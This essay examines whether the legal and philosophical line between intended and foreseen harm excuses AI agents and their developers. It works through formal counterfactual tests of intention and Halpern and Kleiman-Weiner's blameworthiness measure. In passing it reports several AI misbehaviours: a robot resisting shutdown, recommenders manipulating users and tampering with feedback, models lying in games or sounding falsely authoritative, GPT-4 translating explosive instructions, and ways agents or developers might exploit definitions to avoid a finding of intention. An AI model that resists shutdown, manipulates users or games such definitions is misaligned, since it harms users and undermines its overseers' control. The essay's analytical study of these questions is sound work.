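# Whether the Difference Between Intended and Foreseen Harm Lets AI Agents and Their Developers Escape Blame

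## What is the difference between intending a harm and foreseeing it?

Someone intends a harm if they act in order to bring it about, and foresees it if they predict that their action will or might cause it. Moral philosophers and criminal lawyers have long argued over how much this difference matters. The argument now extends to AI agents, software systems that choose and carry out actions by themselves in pursuit of an objective. Researchers have written formal definitions of intention for such agents, under which an agent intends only what it acted in order to bring about. Critics object that these definitions make it too easy to excuse both the agent and the company that built it.

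A case from the Law Commission, the independent body that recommends reforms to the law of England and Wales, shows the difference clearly. The owner of an aircraft puts a bomb on board to claim on the insurance. He does not act in order to kill the passengers, but he knows that they are virtually certain to die if the bomb explodes. Ashton (2021), a computer scientist trying to turn the legal concepts into tests for software, uses the same case in *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* to explain why lawyers need more than one kind of intention.

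### Goal, means and side effect

The owner's goal is the insurance money. Destroying the aircraft is his means, since he has no claim without a wreck. The passengers' deaths are a side effect because his action causes them, but they are neither his goal nor a means to it.

In *Intention, Agency and Criminal Liability*, the philosopher Duff proposes that an effect is intended if the action would have failed, at least in part, without it. If the bomb fizzles and the aircraft lands intact, the owner has failed. If every passenger somehow survives the explosion, he still collects the full insurance payment and his plan has succeeded. The test depends on his reasons for acting, not on how sure he was that the passengers would die. If he had insured a passenger's life instead of the aircraft, that passenger's death would have been his means of getting the money, even though the bomb, the flight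 and the number of dead would be the same.

Means count as directly intended, along with goals. In *Defining and Identifying the Legal Culpability of Side Effects Using Causal Graphs*, Ashton (2022) calls this rule the omelette requirement, presumably because anyone who intends to make an omelette also intends to break the eggs. Ashton cites a 1960 English decision about a man who bribed a mayor in an attempt to expose corruption. The court found that he had still intended to corrupt a public official. Without this rule, almost anyone could escape blame by claiming to have intended only the final result.

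Direct intention is also distinct from desire and from confidence. A patient who goes to the dentist to have a tooth out intends the extraction, even though he does not relish it. An assassin who fires from so far away that he will probably miss still intends the death if the bullet hits. Otherwise, as Ashton observes, people could attempt long shots with impunity. A person can therefore intend a harm he thinks unlikely, as the assassin does, or foresee a harm without directly intending it, like the aircraft owner who is all but certain that people will die.

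Jeremy Bentham gave the distinction its traditional names in *An Introduction to the Principles of Morals and Legislation*. In the passage that Duff quotes, a consequence is directly intentional when the prospect of producing it "constituted one of the links in the chain of causes" that led the person to act. It is obliquely intentional when the person considered it and thought it likely, but the prospect did not move him to act. The owner directly intends the destruction of his aircraft and obliquely intends the deaths. Duff explains that Bentham classed both as intention because he saw no crucial moral difference between them. Philosophers who refuse to call the second kind intention do see such a difference, so their disagreement with Bentham over the word is mostly about responsibility.

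Modern lawyers use "oblique intention" more narrowly than Bentham did. The actor must have known that the side effect was virtually certain, not just likely. *Homicide law* (2025), the Law Commission's call for evidence on reform, gives the example of someone who pushes another person off a high cliff without intending to kill. A jury may, but need not, find that he intended the death in the legal sense.

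Duff thinks each side is partly right, and he separates what a person *intends* from what a person *does intentionally*. In one of his examples, Barrett exploded a bomb against a prison wall to free his Fenian (Irish republican) friends and killed twelve people living nearby. A court convicted him of murder, reasoning that he must have known the bomb was likely to kill. On Duff's analysis, Barrett intended to blow a hole in the wall but did not intend to kill anyone. Yet if he was certain that people would die, he killed them intentionally, because their deaths were a reason not to light the fuse and he lit it anyway.

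On this view, a person is answerable for a side effect when he foresaw it and it counted against acting. Someone who crosses a snowy lawn knows that he will leave footprints, but he has nothing to explain unless there was some reason to keep the snow unmarked. One can hold this view and still accept the narrow definition of intending.

### The levels of fault

For most serious crimes, a prosecutor must prove a state of mind, called mens rea or the fault element, as well as an act. The Law Commission's *Homicide Offences* (2026), a consultation on reforming the English law of killing, lists three main kinds, from most to least blameworthy: intention, recklessness and negligence. The Model Penal Code, a template statute from the American Law Institute that many US states have adapted, has four because it treats knowledge as a separate level. Cases that English lawyers would discuss as oblique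 intention fall roughly under knowledge in the American scheme. Small changes to the aircraft owner's case can illustrate all four levels.

| Level | The actor's state of mind | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Purpose | It is his conscious aim to cause the result. | He bombs the aircraft to kill a rival who is on board. |
| Knowledge | He is aware that the result is practically certain to follow from his conduct. | He bombs the aircraft for the insurance, with passengers on board. |
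| Recklessness | He consciously disregards a substantial and unjustifiable risk of the result. | He knows that a fuel line has cracked, puts off the repair to save money and sells the seats anyway. |
| Negligence | He fails to notice or guard against a risk that a reasonable person would have noticed or guarded against. | He skips the inspections and never learns of the crack. |

Purpose, knowledge and recklessness all depend on what the actor had in mind, whereas negligence depends on a comparison with a reasonable person. An owner who never thought about the fuel line can be negligent for that reason. The distinction will matter for machines, since people can ask what a reasonable designer would have noticed even if the system has nothing resembling a guilty thought.

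Each offence sets a minimum level of fault, and an actor who meets a higher level generally also meets those below it. Murder in England requires an intention to kill or to cause really serious harm, whereas a killing through gross negligence may be manslaughter. A defendant who shows that he intended no serious harm may therefore escape a murder charge but still face one for manslaughter.

Strict liability ranks below all four levels because the prosecution, or the claimant in a civil case, does not have to prove any fault. If a statute made aircraft owners pay for whatever a crash destroys on the ground, an owner who had serviced his aircraft perfectly would owe as much for the same damage as one who had skipped every inspection. Such a rule determines who pays for an accident, but not whether the owner deserves blame.

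### What a reward leaves out

Many AI agents learn by trial and error. The agent tries something, a program scores the outcome with a number called the reward, and the training procedure adjusts the agent to make higher-scoring behaviour more likely. Over many rounds, the agent tends towards whatever behaviour gets the highest average reward. Maximising a reward means only this. The agent need not enjoy the reward or even represent that there is one.

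Suppose a robot earns 100 points for carrying a box across a room and loses one point for every second it takes. The straight path takes ten seconds but knocks over a vase, which a fourteen-second detour would avoid. The straight path scores 90 and the detour 86, so training pushes the robot towards the straight path. Nobody asked the robot to break anything, but because the score doesn't include damage to vases, it would break any number of them to save four seconds.

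A developer who spots the problem can subtract 50 points for a broken vase, so that the detour scores 86 and the route that breaks the vase scores 40. But the room may also contain a cat, a power cable and a sleeping child, and each needs its own penalty. Rewards usually omit most of what people care about because a developer has to write them in advance and in terms that a program can measure. Listing everything that a considerate person would leave undamaged while carrying the box is much harder than checking whether the box has arrived. People rarely spell such things out to each other because they rarely need to.

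Computer scientists use the term "side effect" somewhat differently from lawyers and philosophers. Ashton traces their usage to a 2016 list of leading problems in AI safety by Amodei and colleagues, which defines a side effect as any negative effect of the agent's behaviour that the reward does not explicitly represent. That definition is too broad here. Suppose the robot breaks down a locked door to reach its destination. The damage counts as a side effect under this definition because the reward does not include doors. But breaking the door was the robot's means of delivering the box, so by the ordinary test it was not a side effect.

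The mismatch matters most for systems that learn, because their developers give them an objective but little guidance on how to reach it. A harm the developer never considered may be a step in the agent's plan. Ashton's remedy is to identify the outcomes the agent aims at, then add the intermediate outcomes those require, and count only the remaining effects of its behaviour as side effects.

### The objection

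The objection to intention-based definitions concerns cases like the vase. If a person stood where the vase did, injuring them would not be the agent's goal, since the reward gives no points for it. Nor would it be a means, since the box would have arrived just as quickly had the person been unhurt. If blame requires intention, the agent is not to blame, even if it predicted the injury with near certainty. Its developer can offer the same defence, because the company wanted a robot that delivers boxes, and the injury was neither the point of the product nor a step towards selling it. Neither would then be to blame for an injury that both may have foreseen.

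This is a realistic possibility. Ashton expects that, unless an algorithm actively aims at something criminal, any harm it does is more likely to be a side effect, because pursuing one outcome single-mindedly and with poor common sense leads to careless policies. In later work, he warns that merely labelling a harm a side effect tacitly lowers responsibility for it. If the objection is sound, the definitions fail in the cases where people will most want to use them.

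But the objection moves from a claim about intention to a claim about blame, and from the agent to its developer, and neither step follows automatically. The formal tests address only whether the agent intended the harm, which depends on why it acted as it did.

Whether anyone is to blame is a moral question that intention alone does not settle. Someone who deliberately injures an attacker in self-defence may deserve no blame. The aircraft owner who flies passengers with a cracked fuel line deserves considerable blame, even though he hopes everyone lands safely. Duff distinguishes responsibility from blame. Holding a person responsible for a harm means requiring a justification or an excuse from him, and he is to blame only if he has neither. The answer may also differ between the agent and the company. Even if it makes no sense to blame a robot, one can still ask why its makers tested it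 around vases but never around people.

Legal liability is a duty to pay compensation or suffer punishment, and it does not match blame exactly. Under strict liability, an owner can be liable without being to blame. The Law Commission notes that English law imposes no general duty to rescue a person in danger, so a passer-by who watches a stranger drown may commit no offence, even if others think badly of him.

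AI agents complicate the legal question because, as Ashton points out, they lack legal personality and so cannot commit crimes. Only the people and companies behind them can be criminally responsible. Someone who deliberately uses an algorithm to commit a crime is as guilty as someone who uses any other tool. A harder case, which Ashton takes from the legal scholars Abbott and Sarch, is a system that learns by itself, without instruction from its owner, to do something that would be criminal if a person did it. This may create a responsibility gap, in which no one is criminally responsible for the harm. Ashton allows that an owner who could have foreseen the harm might still be negligent, but negligence is not enough for the more serious crimes that require intention.

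## How do formal definitions decide what an AI agent intends?

Crimes that require intention depend on why someone acted, and an AI agent's reasons are hard to determine. The agent may be unable to explain its reasons, or it may give a false explanation. Computer scientists have therefore developed a test that compares what the agent did with what it would have done if a particular outcome had been certain to happen anyway. If the agent would then have had no reason to prefer the action it took, it acted to bring about that outcome.

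If the aircraft owner knew that a storm was about to wreck his aircraft, he would not plant the bomb, because he could collect the insurance without it. He therefore intends to destroy the aircraft. If he knew instead that the passengers would all die of food poisoning that day whatever he did, he would still plant the bomb, because he would still need the aircraft destroyed to claim the insurance. He therefore does not intend their deaths. Duff's test gives the same results, but to apply it we suppose that the outcome fails to occur, rather than that it occurs regardless.

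### From deleting outcomes to guaranteeing them

An early formal definition of intention came from cognitive scientists who wanted to explain how people judge each other. In *Inference of Intention and Permissibility in Moral Decision Making*, Kleiman-Weiner, Gerstenberg and colleagues (2015) drew each decision as an influence diagram, a graph with nodes for the agent's choices, states of the world and the utilities at stake, and arrows for what affects what. They found the policy, or rule for choosing, with the highest expected utility for the agent. Then they deleted some of the nodes and solved the problem again. If the best policy changed, they counted the outcomes at those nodes as intended, provided that deleting fewer of them would have left the policy unchanged.

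They applied this to the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is heading for five people and the agent can switch it to a side track where it will kill one. The agent assigns a value of 5 to saving the five and −1 to the one death. If the nodes for the man on the side track are deleted, the agent still throws the switch, so his death is a side effect. If the nodes for the five are deleted instead, the agent leaves the switch alone, because throwing it would kill the man and save nobody. In another version, the side track loops back to the main line, and only hitting the man will stop the trolley. In that case the agent intends to hit him but not to kill him, since the trolley would stop even if he survived.

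To compare the model with human judgement, Kleiman-Weiner and colleagues gave 100 online participants 11 versions of the side-track story. The versions differed in how many strangers stood on each track and whether one of the people was the brother of the agent, Hank. In every version, participants were more likely to think that Hank had thrown the switch to save lives than to kill. They were most likely to think he meant to kill when he saved no more lives than he took, or when he sent the trolley towards his brother. The model's predictions correlated with the participants' answers at 0.97 with five adjustable parameters and at 0.95 with three. This is good evidence that the test matches ordinary judgement about trolleys, but the experiment did not cover other kinds of decision.

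The next version, in *Towards Formal Definitions of Blameworthiness, Intention, and Moral Responsibility* (Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, 2018), dropped the deletions. It holds an outcome at the value it would have had under the chosen action, and counts the outcome as intended if some other action then becomes at least as good. The outcome stays in the model with its usual effects, but it no longer depends on the agent's choice. The paper measures blameworthiness separately, and an agent can be blameworthy for an outcome it did not intend.

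### Why the set must be minimal

Under a simple test, an agent intends an outcome only if it would have acted differently had that outcome been guaranteed. This test can fail when an agent acts for several reasons at once, as agents often do. In an example from Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner, Louis wants both his cousin Rufus and Sibella dead, so he plants a bomb at the table where they are having lunch. Suppose each death is worth 50 units to Louis. If Rufus were certain to die anyway, Louis would get 50 without the bomb and 100 with it, so he would still plant it. The same holds for Sibella. The test therefore implies that Louis intends neither death.

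The solution is to guarantee a set of outcomes together. If both deaths are certain, Louis gets his 100 units without the bomb, so he has no reason to plant it. The set containing both deaths therefore passes the test, so he intends each death.

But testing sets of outcomes can count too many outcomes as intended. Suppose Louis gains 100 units from Rufus's death and nothing from Sibella's. Guaranteeing both deaths still removes his reason for planting the bomb, so Sibella's death would count as intended just because it was in the same set as Rufus's. The broken crockery, or any other effect of the bomb, would also count as intended if it were added to the set. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner therefore require the set to be minimal, meaning that no smaller part of it would pass the test by itself. Rufus's death passes by itself, so Sibella's is excluded. When Louis wants both deaths, both stay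 in the set because neither passes by itself.

The result also depends on the reference set, which is Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's term for the alternatives the agent's action is compared with. In one of their examples, someone can rescue Tom and Jim, which will ruin his new shoes, or rescue George, or do nothing. He values each life at 10 units and his shoes at 10.5, and the effort of either rescue counts as a loss of 1 unit. Rescuing George is therefore worth 9 units to him and rescuing Tom and Jim is worth 8.5, so he rescues George.

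If the only alternative in the reference set is doing nothing, the test implies that he intended only to save George. If the set includes rescuing Tom and Jim, the test implies that he chose George partly to keep his shoes dry, because rescuing the two men would be worth 19 units if the shoes were guaranteed safe. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner suggest including whatever society regards as the moral option, but someone who wanted to make an agent's intentions look innocent could leave that option out.

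### Ward's inequality

Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *The Reasons that Agents Act*, adapted the test to machine-learning systems. In their informal version, an agent intends to cause an outcome if another action would be just as good for the agent were the outcome guaranteed under it. For example, Alice intends her plants to grow when she waters them, because she would no longer want to water them if they were certain to grow anyway.

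The formal version uses a structural causal influence model, a diagram with equations that shows how an agent's decision affects other variables and its utility. The diagram represents the world as the agent believes it to be. At the centre of the definition is one inequality:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum U\right] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}_{\hat{\pi}}\left[\sum U_{Y_{\pi|W}}\right]$$

On the left, π is the policy the agent actually follows, U is its utility (summed if there are several sources), and E is the average over everything the agent is unsure about. The left side is therefore the utility the agent expects from the policy it chose.

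On the right, π̂ is an alternative policy from the reference set. Y is the set of variables under test, and W lists the circumstances in which the test holds each of them fixed. In those circumstances, the variable takes the value it would have had under π, even though the agent is following π̂. Everything else follows from π̂. If the right side is at least as large as the left, the alternative is now at least as good as the chosen policy, and the agent's reason for preferring π was to bring about those values. Both Y and W must be minimal, meaning that removing any variable or circumstance would make the inequality fail.

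Ward and colleagues added the circumstances to repair the 2018 definition. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner first find the variables that an agent intends to affect, then treat the best value the agent thinks possible as the one it intends. Ward and colleagues show that this fails for a video recommender whose viewer sometimes falls asleep with the app running. The app counts this as watching, and no outcome is better for the recommender, although nothing it shows can put the viewer to sleep. The 2018 definition therefore implies that the recommender intends the watching on nights when the viewer is asleep, but not on nights when its choice of video keeps him watching.

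Ward's version gives the opposite, sensible answers. On a night when the viewer will fall asleep whatever the recommender does, guaranteeing that the app records him as watching changes nothing, so minimality removes that night from W. The nights when the choice of video matters stay in W. Ward and colleagues also prove that if an agent intentionally causes an outcome, its decision is an actual cause of that outcome in its own model of the world. An agent therefore cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence.

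Ward and colleagues' definition covers only direct intention. They deliberately leave out oblique intention, although it is on Ashton's list of requirements for a legal definition.

### A recommender that forms habits

A simpler recommender shows how the calculation works. It chooses between plain and addictive content. The viewer watches plain content for one hour and addictive content for three, because addictive content creates a habit. C is 1 if he has the habit and 0 if he does not, so he watches for 1 + 2C hours. S = 1 means that he loses sleep, which always happens when he watches for three hours. The recommender's utility is the number of hours watched, so it chooses addictive content.

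The left side of the inequality is 3, the utility of addictive content. The right side is the utility of plain content with some outcome guaranteed.

| Outcome guaranteed under plain content | Hours watched | At least 3? | Does the recommender intend it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | No | |
| Habit (C = 1) | 1 + 2 = 3 | Yes | Yes, as a means |
| Three hours of watching | 3 | Yes | Yes, as the goal |
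| Sleep loss (S = 1) | 1 | No | No |
| Habit and sleep loss together | 3 | Yes | Only the habit, since it passes by itself |

If the viewer already had the habit, plain content would also keep him watching for three hours, and the recommender would have no reason to prefer addictive content, so it intends the habit. If he were going to lose sleep anyway, perhaps because of a new baby, plain content would still keep him watching for only one hour. The recommender would still do better with addictive content, so it does not intend the sleep loss.

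The sleep loss is nevertheless certain, and the recommender's own model predicts it. The habit, the three hours and the sleep loss occur in exactly the same possible situations, which is a serious problem for theories that define intention by the situations in which an outcome occurs. *Hyperintensional Intention* (2025), a paper in formal logic, argues that a logic of intention is wrong if it implies that an agent intends everything the agent knows to be equivalent to what it intends. The causal test avoids the problem by intervening to break the link between the outcomes and checking which of them the recommender's choice depends on.

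### The path through the diagram

In a diagram of the example, arrows run from the decision to the habit, from the habit to the hours watched, and from the hours to the utility. Another arrow runs from the hours to the sleep loss, but no arrow leaves the sleep loss. One can tell from the diagram, without any numbers, that the recommender does not intend the sleep loss.

Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if a causal path runs from its decision through that outcome to its utility. If the decision doesn't affect the outcome, guaranteeing the outcome changes nothing. If the outcome doesn't affect utility, guaranteeing it cannot make an alternative any better. Either way, any set that passes the test still passes without the outcome, so the outcome can never belong to a minimal set.

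The path is necessary for intent but not sufficient. In the trolley problem, the death on the side track lowers the agent's utility, so a path runs through it. Throwing the switch is worth 4 units, five lives saved less one lost. If the man were certain to die anyway, doing nothing would be worth −1, which is still less than 4, so the agent does not intend his death. Ward and colleagues do prove that for any diagram with a suitable path, there are some equations and probabilities under which the agent would intend the outcome.

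Designers can check for the path as a quick screen for harmful means. Earlier work by Everitt and colleagues used the same criterion for instrumental control incentives, which exist where an agent could gain by controlling some variable on the way to its goal. In one of Ward's examples, a robot has to fetch coffee, and someone may try to switch it off first. Resisting the shutdown lies on the path to the coffee. If the robot resists to get the coffee, it intends to resist, even if its designers never thought about shutdown.

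The answer, however, depends on how someone has drawn the diagram. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner show this with the looping trolley track. If hitting the man and killing him are separate variables, the agent intends only to hit him. If a single variable covers both, the agent intends his death. They think the single variable suits an agent who cannot imagine hitting the man without killing him. Similarly, if the recommender's diagram combined "watches for three hours" and "loses sleep" into the single variable "stays up late watching", the lost sleep would move onto the path. The inequality cannot settle which diagram is right, because someone must choose a diagram before applying it.

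### Inferring intention from behaviour

The diagram is meant to represent the agent's beliefs, but no one can read those directly from a trained system. Some systems may not have a suitable model. A model-free agent learns which actions have been rewarded without learning to predict their outcomes. *Model-Free RL Agents Demonstrate System 1-Like Intentionality* (2025) points out that Duff's account of intention does not explicitly require planning. The agent must want an outcome, believe that an action might bring it about and act because of that belief. Training does make an agent more likely to choose actions that lead to a rewarded outcome. But the paper concedes that an agent with no model does not know, when it acts, whether the outcome is possible, which makes it hard to identify the belief that Duff's account requires.

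Ward and colleagues avoid the problem with a behavioural version of the test. An observer changes the environment so that an outcome is certain and checks whether the agent changes its policy. If it does, and no smaller guarantee would have had the same effect, the agent behaviourally intended the outcome. The observer doesn't need to know the agent's utility or beliefs. To test whether the habit-forming recommender intends the habit, engineers could find viewers who already have it and see whether the recommender switches to plain content. They could test for intended sleep loss by checking whether it keeps recommending addictive content to viewers who are already losing sleep for other reasons.

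Ward and colleagues prove that the behavioural test and the inequality give the same answers under two conditions. The agent must be robustly optimal, meaning that it finds the best policy after every change to its environment. It must also keep its original policy only when that policy is strictly better than the alternative. Without the second condition, the test could give the wrong answer about the recommender. Once the viewer has the habit, plain and addictive content both bring three hours of viewing. A recommender that is indifferent between them might go on showing addictive content, and the engineers would wrongly conclude that it had never intended the habit.

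A theorem proved by Richens and Everitt, and restated in *Math for AI safety* (2026), gives some mathematical support for inferring an agent's model from its behaviour. It concerns agents that respond well to changes in their environment. For almost all diagrams that satisfy certain assumptions, such an agent's behaviour determines an approximate causal model of the parts of the environment that affect its utility. The closer the agent comes to the best possible response, the smaller the error, and a perfect agent's behaviour identifies the model exactly. The theorem assumes that the agent is told which change has occurred and copes with every change, conditions that few real systems come close to meeting.

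The behavioural test also applies very widely. Under this test, a thermostat intends to warm the room, because it stops heating if the sun warms the room instead. Ward and colleagues accept that their definition may ascribe intention to any system that adapts, and they consider the definition more appropriate the better the system can be described as maximising a utility.

### CoinRun and GPT-4

The demonstrations in Ward's 2024 paper used systems that are now old. One used agents trained on CoinRun, a two-dimensional video game in which the player runs past obstacles and enemies to collect a coin. Other researchers had already found that an agent trained on the standard levels, where the coin is always at the far right, learns to reach the end of the level rather than to collect the coin. When they placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it kept running to the right. Since a guaranteed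 coin did not change its behaviour, Ward and colleagues conclude that it had not intended to get the coin. Another agent, trained on levels with coins in many different places, no longer headed for the end of the level when the coin was in front of it. By the same reasoning, it did intend to get the coin.

The first agent had kept its skills and used them to run to the wrong place, so incompetence does not explain its failure to adapt. Both agents earned reward for collecting coins, but only one was trying to get the coin, which shows that one cannot infer an agent's intentions from its reward. Ward and colleagues caution that checking every minimal set of outcomes was infeasible, so strictly the experiment shows only that the coin was not a sufficient reason by itself for the first agent's policy.

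Ward and colleagues tested GPT-4, the language model that OpenAI released in 2023, by changing the prompt instead of a game. A user who thought he was having a heart attack asked whether to chew some aspirin. GPT-4 told him to call the emergency number and not to treat himself. When the user added that an ambulance was already on the way, GPT-4 recommended the aspirin. Ward and colleagues take this as evidence that GPT-4 had intended him to get medical help, since it gave different advice once help was certain.

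In another test, they instructed GPT-4 to make the user say "banana". It hinted at a long yellow fruit for breakfast. It stopped hinting if the user mentioned a banana unprompted, but continued if he suggested an apple. By this test, it intended him to say "banana" but not "apple". They then told GPT-4 that the user would say "banana" only after saying "monkey". It steered him towards "monkey" first and moved on once he had said it, as expected if it intended "monkey" as a means to "banana".

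These are a handful of conversations, and the paper gives no success rates. The results also depend on someone deciding when two replies differ enough to count as different policies. Ward and colleagues counted replies as different when their meaning changed, but they acknowledge that a language model's replies can depend on small details of the prompt.

The researchers themselves found one case ambiguous. A user asked GPT-4 to translate French instructions for making C-4, a plastic explosive, and it did. When the user repeated the request but added that he already knew how to make C-4, GPT-4 refused. Taken literally, the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach him to make explosives, because it stopped helping when he would know how anyway.

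Ward and colleagues offer two explanations. GPT-4 may not have recognised what the French text described until the user named it. It would then resemble the man in another of their examples, who is driving to murder his uncle when he loses control of the car and kills a pedestrian who turns out to be the uncle. He did not intend that death, because he did not know who the pedestrian was. Alternatively, GPT-4 may have understood the text all along, and the word "C-4" led it to put avoiding harm ahead of being helpful. In that case, they say, it may have given the instructions intentionally.

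On either explanation, the added sentence drew attention to the explosive as well as guaranteeing an outcome. Researchers could test the effect of that attention with a prompt that names C-4 but does not claim any knowledge of it. If GPT-4 refused that prompt too, its refusal would not be evidence that it had wanted the user to learn anything. Researchers would still need to find out whether GPT-4 had recognised the instructions, perhaps by asking it in a separate conversation what the text was about.

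### Tests on newer systems

*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) suggests that this ambiguity is not limited to one prompt. People can usually take an animal's drives for granted and infer its beliefs. A dog wants food, so its behaviour near an unattended plate shows whether it has noticed the plate. The paper argues that with language models, people are often unsure of both the goals and the beliefs, so many combinations fit the same behaviour. For example, one explanation of the C-4 refusal attributes different beliefs to GPT-4, and the other attributes different goals. The paper suggests that software agents may be easier to study, because their actions can contradict what they say.

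*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) accepts that experiments on behaviour can in principle identify an agent's goal. This requires an observer who can redesign the environment freely and an agent that sees everything relevant, maximises its utility and generalises perfectly to new situations. The paper considers these assumptions unlikely to hold for language model agents. A change in such an agent's behaviour is still evidence about its reasons, but weaker than it would be for an ideal agent under Ward's theorem.

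Some researchers still compare alternative situations but look for something narrower than intention. In *Lying to Win*, Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues (2026) had language models choose an object in a game of twenty questions. They then split the conversation into parallel copies and counted a model as deceptive if it denied its chosen object in all of them. This shows that the model contradicted itself, which is easier to establish than why it did so. In *Towards Responsible AI*, Cano Córdoba (2025) replaces the yes-or-no verdict with a score called the intention quotient. He uses this score, a measure of the agent's agency, and counterfactual versions of events to analyze past cases in which an autonomous system caused harm.

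Another method is to read the reasoning an agent writes while it works. In *When Benign Inputs Lead to Severe Harms* (2026), evaluators do this for agents that operate computers and sometimes do damage in response to harmless requests. They decide whether the harmful behaviour was an intended goal or a mistake made in pursuit of a harmless one. This avoids the need to construct an alternative situation for every outcome, but it relies on the written reasoning reflecting why the agent acted. The recommender also does not clearly fit either category, because it neither aims at the lost sleep nor makes a mistake about it.

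## Does the definition clear an agent whose harm is a by-product of reward?

Under Ward's inequality, the habit-forming recommender does not intend its viewer's sleep loss, even though its model predicts the loss with certainty. Critics think this excuses too much. Ashton observes that such side effects are always unintended under the definitions that rest on counterfactual comparisons.

A harm that has no effect on an agent's utility cannot be among the agent's reasons for acting, so the agent does not intend it, even if the agent predicts it perfectly and causes it every day.

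### Putting a price on the harm

The developer could penalize the harm, but the recommender might still cause it without intending it under the definition. Suppose the developer subtracts 1 from the recommender's utility whenever the viewer loses sleep. Addictive content then scores 3 − 1 = 2 and plain content still scores 1, so the recommender still chooses addictive content. To test whether it intends the sleep loss, suppose the viewer would lose sleep under plain content too. Plain content would then score 1 − 1 = 0, and the recommender would still do better with addictive content, so it does not intend the sleep loss.

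| Penalty for sleep loss | Addictive content | Plain content | Plain content with sleep loss guaranteed | Recommender's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3 | 1 | 1 | Addictive |
| 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 | Addictive |
| 1.9 | 1.1 | 1 | −0.9 | Addictive |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | −2 | Plain |

No penalty for sleep loss can make the loss intended under the definition. If the viewer would lose sleep whichever content the recommender showed, the penalty would apply either way, and addictive content would still give two units more reward. A penalty above 2 makes the recommender choose other content, but then the viewer sleeps, so there is no harm to intend.

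The penalty adds an arrow from the sleep loss to the utility, so checking the diagram is no longer enough to rule out an intention to cause the loss, and one also has to do the arithmetic.

Ashton (2021), in *Extending counterfactual accounts of intent to include oblique intent*, gets the same result for the aircraft owner. The owner gains 100 units from the insurance money if he plants the bomb, or 1 unit if he goes shopping instead, and he loses some number of units if the passengers die. He will plant the bomb as long as he loses fewer than 99 units from the deaths. Under Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's 2018 definition, he intends to collect the insurance but not to kill anyone, whether he loses 98 units and comes close to going shopping instead, or loses 1 and hardly cares about the deaths.

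Adding the penalty makes the objection harder to dismiss. When the utility omits a harm, one can say that the agent never took it into account. With the penalty, the recommender weighs the lost sleep against two extra hours of viewing, and the viewing counts for more. That looks more like a decision to cause the harm than an oversight.

### Designing for a clean verdict

If blame depended on intention alone, developers would have a reason to leave harms out of the objective. Penalizing a harm creates a record that the developer considered it, and a penalty large enough to prevent the harm would reduce performance. A developer who left the harm out would avoid both and be judged the same way.

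A developer could also interfere with what the agent believes, since an agent cannot intend an outcome it believes it cannot influence. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan et al., 2023) describes a method, meant as a safety measure, for making a system ignore an incentive. The system chooses its actions using a deliberately inaccurate causal model, in which its outputs have no effect on certain parts of the user's state. For example, a recommender has no incentive to create habits if its model leaves out the effect of content on habits.

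The recommender may still create the habit. Suppose addictive content also holds people's attention slightly longer on first viewing, for 1.2 hours instead of 1. The recommender would choose it for the extra 0.2 hours, and viewers would form the habit just as before, but the habit would now count as unintended. The technique is worth using because it removes one incentive to cause the harm, but the harm can still occur without that incentive.

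Another option is a model-free learner, which makes no predictions, so it is hard to argue that it foresaw a harm. Ward's behavioural test can work without predictions, but it requires the agent to change its behaviour when its circumstances change. A learner that cannot tell which viewers already have the habit will show all of them the same content, so the test will find no intention to form habits. Engineers could partly correct for this by retraining the learner on viewers who already have the habit and checking whether it still favours addictive content.

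Ashton considers algorithms that exploit the definitions of intention. His own definition requires the agent to have had an alternative, so an algorithm might avoid acting intentionally by deliberately narrowing its future choices to one. It might also misjudge how likely a harm is. He presents these as possibilities and cites no system that has done either to escape a finding of intention.

None of these devices settles whether the developer is to blame. Carroll and colleagues stress that describing a system's intent does not absolve its designers of responsibility for making it safe. A company that chose a learning system because the system could not predict harm would also come close to wilful blindness, which courts sometimes treat as knowledge.

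### Harms that serve as means

The definition also clears fewer agents than critics tend to think, because an agent can intend a harm that isn't part of its reward, as the recommender intends the habit. Removing a harm from the objective therefore does not guarantee that the definition will clear the agent. The developer would have to make sure that the harm never helps the agent earn reward.

Many of the harms people fear from reward-seeking systems help those systems earn reward. Carroll and colleagues describe a recommender that draws viewers into a long video series, which they keep watching because of the time they have already invested rather than out of interest. Their sense of being trapped keeps them watching. Carroll and colleagues also discuss language models trained on human approval, which often sound authoritative when they are wrong. One possible explanation is that an authoritative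 tone leads raters to approve of the answers. If so, the raters' misplaced confidence is a means to the reward.

In a related problem called feedback tampering, a system influences its user to give better feedback without serving him any better. Here too, the system gets its reward by changing the user. If a system chose any of these behaviours because of its effect on people, then by Ward's test it intended that effect. The effect is a by-product of reward only in the sense that nobody wrote it into the reward.

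The objection therefore applies only to harms that contribute nothing to the score, such as the viewer's lost sleep or the vase that the robot knocks over while crossing the room. These harms can still be numerous and serious, and the definition does clear the agent of intending them.

### Blame without intention

To be cleared of intending a harm is not to be cleared of blame for it. Ward and colleagues define only direct intention, and Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner's separate measure of blameworthiness does not refer to intention at all. It compares the agent's action with an alternative:

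$$\text{degree of blameworthiness} = \delta \times \frac{N - \text{extra cost of the alternative}}{N}$$

Here δ is how much more likely the harm was under the chosen action than under the alternative. The fraction reduces the blame if the alternative would have cost the agent more. N is a number larger than the cost of any available action, and the larger it is, the less a difference in cost reduces the blame. If there are several alternatives, the degree of blame is the highest value that any of them gives.

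Addictive content makes the viewer's sleep loss certain and plain content avoids it, so δ is 1. If plain content is no more costly to show, the fraction is also 1, and the recommender is fully blameworthy for a harm it did not intend. A company might reply that the two lost hours of viewing should count as a cost, which would lower the fraction. Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner have in mind costs such as effort, danger and emotional upheaval, but they acknowledge that what counts as a cost depends partly on whoever builds the model.

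They reach the same verdict on the trolley problem, where someone who diverts the trolley to save five people is fully blameworthy for the one death, even though he did not intend it. The figure measures only his contribution to that death and leaves out the five lives he saved, so it is not a judgement of his conduct as a whole, which few people would condemn.

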